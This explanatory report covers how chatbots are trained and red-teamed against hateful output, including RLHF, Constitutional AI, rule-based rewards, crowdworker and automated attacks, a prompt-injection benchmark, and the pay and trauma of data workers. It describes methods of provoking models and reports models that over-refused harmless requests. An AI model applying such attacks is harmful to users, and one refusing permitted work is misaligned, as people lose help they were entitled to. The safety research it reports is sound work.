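InstructGPT's training objective also included a term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had made the model worse at several standard tests. This text came from the same kind of data from which GPT-3 had learned to produce abuse, and the researchers suggest filtering it.

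One simpler variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot on the human choices without a separate reward model. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), RLHF is still the dominant technique, and DPO raises most of the same questions because it depends on the same human preferences.

The reward model can hardly be more consistent than the people it learns from. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and in a test the reward models predicted their choices with 72% accuracy. To save money, OpenAI had only one annotator judge most comparisons. It published the agreement rate, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found most of their methods sections gave no such figure.

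### InstructGPT was polite when asked to be

InstructGPT reduced toxic output less than its reputation might suggest. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on 1,729 sentence openings from Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts collection, chosen so that toxic openings were well represented. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for something toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Human raters confirmed the results with and without the request for respect. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

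The instructions to the annotators largely explain this. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, and reversed the order only for the final evaluation. The annotators also saw little sensitive content, which appeared in only 0.9% of the prompts they wrote answers to and 6.9% of those whose answers they ranked. Their work taught the model to follow instructions, and it followed hateful ones too.

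The version trained only on the written answers was the least toxic in this test, but its continuations were also the least natural, and raters liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or broken, which would make them less likely to offend.

OpenAI first asked annotators to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they had to guess too much about how somebody might use it. The company replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group.

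### A model that ranks its own answers

Late in 2022, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried using a language model instead of people to rank harmful answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They then asked the model to criticise its own answer, for instance by pointing out anything racist, sexist or toxic, and to rewrite it. Each time, the program drew one instruction at random from a list based on 16 principles, the "constitution". After four rounds of criticism and revision per prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

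This model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. One principle asked which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judging model gave each answer a probability, and the reward model learned to predict it, so an answer given 70% was not treated as a clear win. When the judging model wrote out its reasoning first, it became almost certain of every choice, and the chatbot trained on those choices gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The rest was ordinary RLHF.

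The model made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but people still did much of the work. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and human annotators made all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers also judged the finished models, and found the one trained with AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human rankings of harm.

That comparison somewhat favoured the new method. The earlier annotators had been encouraged to choose the less harmful answer, which was often evasive, so the model trained on their choices learned to be evasive. For the new test, Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that dodged the subject, if both were equally harmless, which counted against the older model. The experiment still shows that AI feedback could replace human ranking of harm without an obvious loss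 of quality.

Too much training also made the model harsh towards users or led it to add stock phrases of comfort. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, a question from OpenAI's 2021 test, it firmly rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, which seemed to help.

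### Rules in place of rankings

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed system that OpenAI built. Under its hate speech policy, the model should refuse requests for hateful content with a short apology and no lecture, but help users classify a hateful passage or summarise a historical event.

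The researchers broke the policies into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the program combines the estimates with the ordinary reward for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a number calculated from the estimates, in the simplest case the probability that one statement is true, and each w is a weight. Finding the weights required four answers to each prompt, all written by a model: an ideal one, two with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one with forbidden content. For harmless requests, the faulty answers could include refusals. A program then adjusted the weights until the ideal answer had the highest total reward as often as possible. This took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

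Only a large model gave useful estimates. The smallest model tested judged about 44% of the statements correctly, and the largest about 94%. OpenAI's own researchers, who knew the policy well, labelled 518 answers by hand to measure this accuracy and to improve the wording of the questions.

Mu and colleagues compared the result with a model trained on human rankings of safety. The annotators for that model had worked on similar material for several months. Members of the research team then judged both models and a third trained only to be helpful, without knowing which was which.

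| Training | Free of forbidden content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human rankings was the safest, but it turned down about one in seven harmless requests. Declining a request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. The model trained with rules struck a better balance between safety and over-refusal, but it was less safe. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, it produced forbidden content about 4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human rankings. Which model is better depends on how much a company minds each kind of mistake.

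An earlier version of the human-ranked model had refused every harmless request in the test. The researchers traced this to the training data. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a bad example, so the reward model was trained on too few refusals with low scores. The annotators had followed their instructions, which asked for varied answers but did not say how many should be refusals. The imbalance had this effect even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The researchers corrected it by adding refusals from a list of about 50.

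In another of their examples, annotators ranked replies about self-harm, and some favoured answers that gave an American hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere. If the company used rules, it could correct such a preference by changing a sentence, but with human rankings it might have to collect the data again.

### Rewarding an answer that is both safe and useful

For GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, OpenAI changed what it rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training had concentrated on whether to refuse a request, so a model could be fooled by a harmful request in innocent wording. The new method judges the answer instead. One model scores it for safety against the written policy, another scores it for helpfulness, and the program multiplies the two:

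reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, and both run from 0 to 1. A hateful essay that the user asked for might score 0.9 for helpfulness, but its safety score of 0 makes the reward 0. A curt refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A refusal that explains the reason and offers to discuss the history of the prejudice might get 0.7. In the rule-based system, the program added the scores, so a very helpful answer could in principle make up for a broken rule. Multiplying the scores prevents this when the violation is serious.

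A model also writes the examples for the stage before this one. It receives a prompt and the relevant policy, reasons about the policy, and then answers the prompt. A second model discards unsafe answers, and the chatbot trains on the rest without seeing the policy. No one in this process obviously does the job that the professional writer did in 2021.

In OpenAI's tests, the new training made models safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and more helpful overall. The tests covered hate speech, but more than half of the roughly 9,000 prompts were about illegal activity, so the results are not strong evidence about hate. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the faster of the two main GPT-5 models did significantly worse than its predecessor at avoiding threatening hate. Academic researchers have continued in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, describes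 a way to keep the refusal while steering the model towards an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### The work that people still do

Somebody has to write the principles, and Anthropic's researchers said they chose the 16 in their first experiment in a fairly ad hoc way. Their successor, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail how Claude should behave and lists "several Claude models" among its authors. In *Claude's new constitution*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the constitution's length at over 35,000 tokens, or roughly 26,000 words. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses the document to criticise and revise its own answers in training, so that Anthropic does not rely solely on human feedback.

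OpenAI's staff also had to rewrite policy for the new method. The rule on illegal activity used to depend on whether a user was asking for advice or instructions. It now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, which is a finer judgement and takes longer to explain.

People also check the AI models that judge answers. *SHARD* (2026), a study of another way to make safe answers more helpful, compared an AI judge's verdicts on pairs of answers with those of three crowdworkers. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the crowdworkers' majority in 76% of cases. The comparison covered only 50 pairs, and agreement among the crowdworkers was moderate, so it is hard to say how many of the remaining cases were the judge's mistakes.

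AI companies still use human data in training. OpenAI lists material from "human trainers and researchers" among the sources for GPT-5, but does not say how much there was or what it covered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers still rely mainly on human feedback to make models helpful and harmless. It adds that nobody outside the companies knows how much they use AI to help people evaluate answers when training their most advanced models.

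Staff tend to handle the hard cases. When automatic grading showed that a GPT-5 model had become worse at avoiding sexually exploitative content, OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and concluded that they broke the policy, but not severely. Ordinary annotators may struggle to make such judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's ratings of equally dangerous prompts could differ by 100 points when only the wording changed, and proposes expert review to find the material that non-specialists cannot judge reliably.

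## Paying people to provoke the chatbot

Annotators can mark down only the hateful answers they see, and ordinary questions rarely produce any, so companies pay red teamers to provoke the chatbot. The name comes from computer security, where a friendly team attacks a system to find its weak points before an enemy does. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company at first relied mainly on people for red teaming, a term that now also covers testing by AI models.

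A tester talks to the chatbot and tries to get it to say something hateful. If it does, the tester saves the conversation and records what kind of abuse it contains and how serious it is. The company retrains the model on these failures, using either better written answers or a reward model. Testers then attack the new version, and the process repeats.

Somebody has to decide whether an output is a failure before it can be fixed. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that some of what testers find falls under no existing rule, so OpenAI has to write a new rule or change the behaviour it wants. Testers who get an early version, without safety training, can show what the model is capable of, but the company may fix much of what they find before release anyway. Testers who get the finished product see what users see,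 sometimes after its release.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attempts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed account of one such exercise at Anthropic, from a time when chatbots were far weaker than they are now. The company recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the rest through Upwork. They earned California's minimum wage or somewhat more, and the researchers did not know what relevant expertise any of them had.

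Each worker held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Anthropic warned workers about upsetting content and let them choose their own topics. At every turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Having two replies doubled the chances of catching a bad answer and produced comparisons for training a reward model. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end of each, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic did not define "harmful", so the workers applied their own standards.

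Anthropic assigned the workers at random to one of twelve models without telling them which. The models were of four types, each in sizes of 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The preference model in the table is a reward model that the company trained on the workers' choices.

| Type | How it produced its replies | As the model grew |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Followed one sample conversation | No clear change |
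| Prompted | Followed 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No clear change |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies, of which the preference model picked the two least harmful | No clear change |
| RLHF | Had further training to earn high scores from the preference model | Harder to provoke |

Nearly half of the attempts, 17,739, were against the largest prompted model. Anthropic needed so many because the workers' choices in those attempts trained the preference model, which both rejection sampling and RLHF depend on. The study therefore covers one full cycle, in which people attacked a model, Anthropic used their choices to build safer ones, and people attacked those.

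Workers reported success in about 35% of their attempts. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to provoke overall, but Ganguli and colleagues thought that they were often harmless only because they were evasive. These models also take a lot of computation to run, because they write 16 replies and discard most of them. RLHF takes more computation during training but much less afterwards.

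The best-known result, that RLHF models become harder to provoke as they grow, is less certain than it sounds. It is based on the preference model's automatic harmlessness score, and Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on that kind of score. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. By the automatic score, the largest RLHF and rejection-sampling models were equally hard to provoke, but both still produced some clearly harmful replies.

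The result for the prompted models is a better argument for paying testers. In Anthropic's earlier work, the 14 sample conversations had made models less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, the fixed collection of sentence openings, but they made no noticeable difference against live testers. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than the testers. A live tester can try something else when an attempt fails.

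### A few people did most of the attacking

About 50 people made about 80% of the attempts, and some workers were much better at the task than others. The main results held when the researchers accounted for both facts, but the collection still largely reflects what a few dozen people thought to try. Some of the other attempts were of little use. Anthropic paid for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some workers reused one sentence pattern with different words filled in.

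The group was also not very diverse. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, 10 were Black, 3 were Asian and 1 was Middle Eastern or North African. The survey was anonymous, so Anthropic could not check whether a worker's background affected what they found. It probably did, at least for insults that mainly their targets would recognise.

To find out what the workers had tried to elicit, Anthropic had reviewers from Upwork label a random sample of 1,000 attempts, half against the largest prompted model and half against the largest RLHF model. Discrimination and hate speech were among the five most common targets, along with violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent conduct such as lying. Attempts to elicit the non-violent conduct succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler.

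The reviewers also rated whether each attempt had worked, and they often disagreed with one another and with the worker who made it. Their agreement on the five-point scale was 0.32 by Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49.

Even 38,961 attempts left large gaps. The models had learned some programming, but nobody in the sample of workers tried to misuse that ability. A few Anthropic employees who knew the models well tested them informally and found a type of successful attack that does not appear in the collection.

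### What outside experts added to the GPT-4 tests

OpenAI chose testers for their expertise when it tested GPT-4. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and worked with more than 50, according to the system card (a company's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The experts attacked an early version of the model, then later versions as OpenAI added protections.

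Relatively few of the experts were there to test for hateful language. OpenAI lists 13 main fields, and the closest are fairness and "trust and safety", the industry's term for work against abuse on online platforms. Most of the others, such as chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity and economics, have little to do with hateful language. OpenAI also counts lived experience as expertise, which is reasonable for this subject, but it means an "expert" may not have studied hate speech.

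When testers deliberately probed the early version, it produced hate speech, discriminatory language and incitement to violence. They also found prejudice expressed without abusive words. Some versions, for example, hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. A toxicity filter would probably pass such an answer, because it is polite and its fault is treating the question as open.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse many hateful requests, and the released version was much safer but still not reliable. In one published comparison, the released version answered a request for antisemitic text with a statement of dislike for Jews. OpenAI also warned that refusals can introduce bias if the model declines to demean one group but agrees to demean another. A tester who tries only one group would miss this bias.

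The experts had blind spots too. Most had a university education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that this probably influenced how they tested the model on politics and values. The two exercises suggest that specialists and crowdworkers find different things, but they do not show whether specialists are better at finding hate, because Anthropic and OpenAI tested different models for different purposes.

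### Native speakers in eight languages

A fluent speaker can recognise hatred that an outsider would miss. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, paid native speakers of English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino to write prompts that might draw out harmful answers. The resulting Aya red-teaming collection contains 7,419 prompts and covers hate as well as other harms, including self-harm.

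The writers marked each prompt as "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, and "local" if understanding it required cultural or historical knowledge. About 34% were local. One Filipino prompt is about the schooling of the Badjao, an indigenous group whom the country's education system has left out. A reader who does not know that history could underestimate the insult. The local share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, though the difference may reflect the particular writers as much as the languages.

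The researchers then took 100 prompts from each language for training, had a language model write variations, and had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers to each. They used the results to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model in six of the languages. Training on local examples alone worked best, even against global harms. After fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model gave harmful answers to 8.0% of the global prompts, compared with 12.9% when the training included both local and global examples. If that holds for larger models, local examples are worth paying for even when a company cares mostly about its other markets.

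GPT-4 also rated those answers, however. Native speakers who rated a sample of answers in the same six languages found roughly twice as much harm as GPT-4 did.

| Training | Harmful, according to GPT-4 | Harmful, according to native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| DPO alone | 22.3% | 38.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% |

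Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement as high because GPT-4's verdicts matched the native speakers' on 67% to 82% of the answers, depending on the model. Both also ranked the four models in the same order. So GPT-4 was good enough to show which training worked better, but a company that used it to measure the remaining harm would have been off by about half. Newer models may well be more accurate.

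Microsoft's experience was more encouraging. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by the company's red team, reports that language models judge simple matters well, including whether a reply contains hate speech, but do worse in specialised fields such as medicine. The team also tested a Microsoft model whose later training, including its safety training, was only in English. Its refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. All three have plenty of text online, and the team says that smaller languages need more study, as does the question of what counts as harm in different cultures. A model can refuse crude slurs in every language and still miss an insult like the one in the Badjao example.

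### Automated attackers

Human testers are slow, and retraining needs far more examples than they can write. A common compromise is to have people find a weakness and a program write more examples of it. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its human testers, had GPT-4 write more like them, and used another GPT-4 program to check the system's responses. Ahmad and colleagues explain that the company can then repeat the test quickly and cheaply on later versions.

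Microsoft's red team built a free toolkit called PyRIT for similar purposes. It can vary a prompt, run a whole conversation, score the replies, and repeat the same attempt many times to estimate how often it succeeds. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent lets customers use the toolkit's functions to scan their own chatbots.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a model trained to attack other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company trained the attacker and a group of defending models together. The attacker earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting while still completing their task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new weaknesses to keep earning rewards. OpenAI then used the attacker's output in training GPT-5.6.

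In one set of prompt-injection tests, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. Prompt injection means hiding instructions for an AI agent in a web page or an email. Success is fairly easy to verify, because the agent either carries out the hidden instruction or doesn't. Identifying hateful text often requires judging meaning and context, so GPT-Red may not have the same advantage there. OpenAI's announcement includes no comparison for hateful text.

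The 2026 system cards show a similar emphasis. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, but not hate. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training, to check that GPT-6 Astra could resist more than the attackers it was trained against.

Another test in the card uses attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Even a model with a 1% chance of giving way on each attempt would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. Automated attackers can easily make that many attempts, which would take a paid tester days.

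### What companies still give to people

People are still part of the process at both companies. OpenAI tested Astra partly on difficult requests from human red teaming, and says it also ran internal and external tests before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that the company uses crowdworkers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The statement gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the work crowdworkers now do or how much of it concerns hate.

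Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that people are still needed to decide which risks to test, define new kinds of harm and judge how a reply would affect someone. They add that much research assumes a hostile user, although ordinary users sometimes get harmful output without trying. They consider this probably the worse failure. In one exercise, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people at work without specifying anyone's gender, repeated each request 50 times, and labelled the results by hand to look for stereotypes. These requests were not attacks, so a program that searches only for ways around a refusal would not be designed to try them.

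### Whether the testing can be finished

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations, and it concluded that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". One reason is a theoretical result, which the team cites, that if a language model has any chance of producing a given text, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. RLHF makes hateful text less likely but not impossible.

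Fixes also create work because they can introduce new faults, so Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair. The rules change too, as companies and governments revise what they want. So do the ways people attack, and Anthropic updated its tests of longer conversations for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up.

Microsoft's team therefore aims to make attacks more trouble than they are worth. It hopes that better engineering will make today's common attacks much less of a threat, as it did with the buffer overflow, a programming error that caused serious security problems in the early 2000s. The comparison works well for someone who is trying to extract hateful text and might give up, but less well for a user who receives some by accident, since that user isn't attempting an attack and so can't be deterred from one.

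In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey of the field, Feffer and Sinha (2024) accept that red teaming can be valuable but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Their criticism applies most clearly when a company announces only that experts have tested a chatbot. Readers could better judge that claim if they knew which version the experts tested, when, on what subjects, and what backgrounds the experts had. Ahmad and colleagues list all of these among the details a developer might publish.

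## The workers: pay, trauma and protection

The best-known account of how this work affects people is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation of a project in which Kenya-based employees of Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm, labelled text for OpenAI. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

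OpenAI began sending text to Sama in November 2021, under three contracts worth about $200,000. About three dozen workers labelled it in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to a toxic content detector that it later built into ChatGPT. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the workers were specialists in extremism or abuse, although OpenAI said it had understood that people with specific training would handle sensitive material.

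### Pay and workload at Sama

Most of the workers were agents, the most junior grade. According to three employees, an agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. Agents also received a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. An agent working nine-hour shifts took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 if they exceeded every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could take home up to $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range.

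OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, slightly more than an agent on $1.32 an hour took home for a whole shift. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, and the pay of quality analysts and team leaders. Any outsourcing firm has such overheads, so the difference was not all profit, but the published figures do not show how much of it was.

Sama and its workers also disagreed about the workload. Three employees said Sama expected them to read and label between 150 and 250 passages per shift, while Sama put the number at 70. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Working without breaks, an agent would have just over two minutes per passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight at 70. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, so an agent could get through 250 only if most passages were short. At $1.32 an hour, an agent would have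 taken home between 5 and 8 cents per passage by the workers' count. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

### Distress and counselling

All four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of bestiality committed in front of a young child. He said he read passages like that all week, and by Friday the images had disturbed him.

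Sama offered "wellness" counselling, but the four employees said the sessions were unhelpful and rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said this was incorrect, and that workers were entitled to both kinds, with licensed therapists available at any time. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a worker can have a right to counselling and still be unable to leave the desk without missing a target.

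OpenAI said it had believed that Sama provided individual counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers refuse any task without penalty. OpenAI researchers Markov and colleagues described similar safeguards for their annotators in 2022. The TIME investigation suggests that a client can believe such protections exist when some workers have no effective access to them.

The interviews are good evidence that reading graphic text can cause distress, but weaker evidence that reading hate speech does. Four of about three dozen people described their own symptoms, and the article does not say which team each belonged to. The only passage it describes as causing lasting visions was about sexual abuse. Someone who reads racist threats for months may suffer differently, particularly if the threats are aimed at their own group.

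### Why the contracts ended early

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, and delivered a sample of 1,400. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI mentioned illegal categories only after the work began. It said it ended the pilot and gave notice on its other OpenAI projects when its East African staff raised concerns. Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. It said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse and had not opened the images listed under that code, so it could not confirm what they showed.

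Four employees said their managers gave them another reason for the decision: TIME had published an investigation into Sama's moderation work for Facebook on 14 February. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work.

Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. The bonus had made up about 29% of an agent's combined basic salary and bonus. Sama told the workers that it did not want to expose them to such content again. According to one worker, the labellers replied that the work was how they provided for their families.

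### Sama after the OpenAI project

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation and language work and concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. Later evidence from Sama is therefore mostly about different tasks, but it shows whether the company kept its promises to its workers.

Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford, gave Sama 3 points out of 10 for working conditions, down from 5 in 2023. The fall does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse, because some of the 2023 points rewarded promises, while the later assessment counted a promise only if it had led to a concrete improvement. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had kept 7 of its 24 earlier commitments. Sama refused access to its sites and did not approve a company-wide survey. Fairwork instead interviewed 32 workers it found through unions, academics and social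 media, so they may not be typical.

Pay at Sama had risen less than the company's reforms might suggest. In August 2025 it raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, or about $238. In dollars, this is almost exactly the basic salary and bonus that an agent on the OpenAI project received four years earlier. Fairwork found that the new salary was still below independent estimates of a living wage. Sama's own estimate left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants.

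By 2026 Sama's staff were also training AI systems for Meta, the owner of Facebook. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes one such worker's night shifts, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., when Meta's software recorded everything from her productivity to her bathroom breaks. That work ended in April. Sama promised counselling and help with the transition, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama had told its creditors it was winding down and selling its assets.

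### Other people who train AI systems

Workers have also described harm from AI jobs that did not involve hate speech. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI company. In a second job he wrote the messages of supposed AI companions, sexting with strangers who may have thought they were talking to a machine. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Asia developed insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and sexual difficulties, and eventually stopped. His testimony cannot show how much harm comes from labelling racist or misogynistic text.

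Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan organisation that campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health services, and for an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. These agreements make it harder for workers to warn one another or tell researchers what they were asked to read, so they probably limit what outsiders can learn about harm.

Data workers in the United States are also poorly paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA (a union of workers at Google's parent company) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. Three unpaid hours a week would reduce the real rate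 for someone on the median wage and hours to about $13.60 an hour, and eight would reduce it to $11.76.

Only 23% of the American workers had health insurance from their employer, which limits their access to therapy if the material distresses them. And 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. The survey covers many kinds of data work, including rating the quality of Google's search results, so it is better evidence about pay and insecurity than about the effects of hateful text. A union also has an interest in documenting poor conditions.

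In the United Kingdom, a trainer named John earned $15 an hour, which was a few cents above the minimum wage at the time. Over three months, he spent 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Including the training, his pay averaged $11.25 an hour.

The Data Workers' Inquiry supports workers in studying their own workplaces. Its researchers include 19 data workers from Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany. One of the Kenyans, Mophat Okinyi, examined what happened after the labelling platform Remotasks shut down thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. Workers can often learn things from colleagues that an outsider would not hear, although several of these researchers are also campaigners. Much of the project's material on psychological harm in Kenya, including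 a study of trauma and drug dependency by Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, comes from people who moderated posts for Meta.

### How far the evidence from social media applies

Many of the Kenyan accounts of trauma come from social media moderators, who do related work. Some of them worked for Sama, the company that also employed OpenAI's labellers. In February 2022, TIME reported that Sama's Facebook moderators watched videos of executions, rape and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour.

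A chatbot's annotators usually read text, while a moderator may see footage of a real killing and have to judge it while the post may still be spreading. Labelling insults for a language model may therefore not cause PTSD at the same rate. But the two jobs share some of the likely causes, such as constant exposure, production targets and insecure contracts, so the moderators' experience is a reason to take precautions for annotators even where direct evidence is missing.

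HapaKenya (2026) reports that former moderators, including Daniel Motaung, are suing Sama and Meta in Kenya for more than $1.6 billion over alleged human trafficking and unfair dismissal. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a claim by 30 former moderators for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each if divided equally. These sums are demands and do not measure proven harm.

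A main issue in the Kenyan dispute is whether Meta can avoid responsibility because Sama was the formal employer. In November 2026, Ngugi reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, had called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The group argued that the present arrangement leaves workers pursuing a contractor. TIME had reported Sama's liquidation eight days earlier. This makes the argument more pressing, because a defunct contractor cannot run a counselling programme and may have little left to pay claims.

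### Lawsuits over chatbot training

On 17 January 2025, contractors sued the data-labelling company Scale AI over psychological harm from training AI. According to Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*, they sued in a federal court in California and accused the companies involved of failing to disclose how disturbing the work would be. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, on ClassAction.org, reports that the six plaintiffs worked through Scale's platform Outlier and want to represent thousands of others. They say they had to deal with images, videos and prompts about suicidal thoughts, sexual predation and child abuse.

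This case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, is more relevant to chatbots than the claims against Meta. It could also reach beyond traditional labelling, because the complaint concerns people who engage with disturbing prompts as well as people who classify finished text. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, teaching a model to recognise harmful material can require people to label it repeatedly, which is tedious and potentially dangerous. The complaint contains allegations by the workers and their lawyers, not a court's finding that the work caused their symptoms.

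Scale had already faced a lawsuit over wages that included complaints about disturbing tasks. Scale spokesperson Tom Channick said that workers receive advance notice and can earn significant sums, Benzinga reported. A San Francisco court later gave preliminary approval to a $12.5 million settlement for people who worked for Scale in California between December 2020 and February 2026. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a summary by the law firm King & Siegel, describes the settled claims as wage and hour claims, so the settlement does not establish whether the work made anyone ill.

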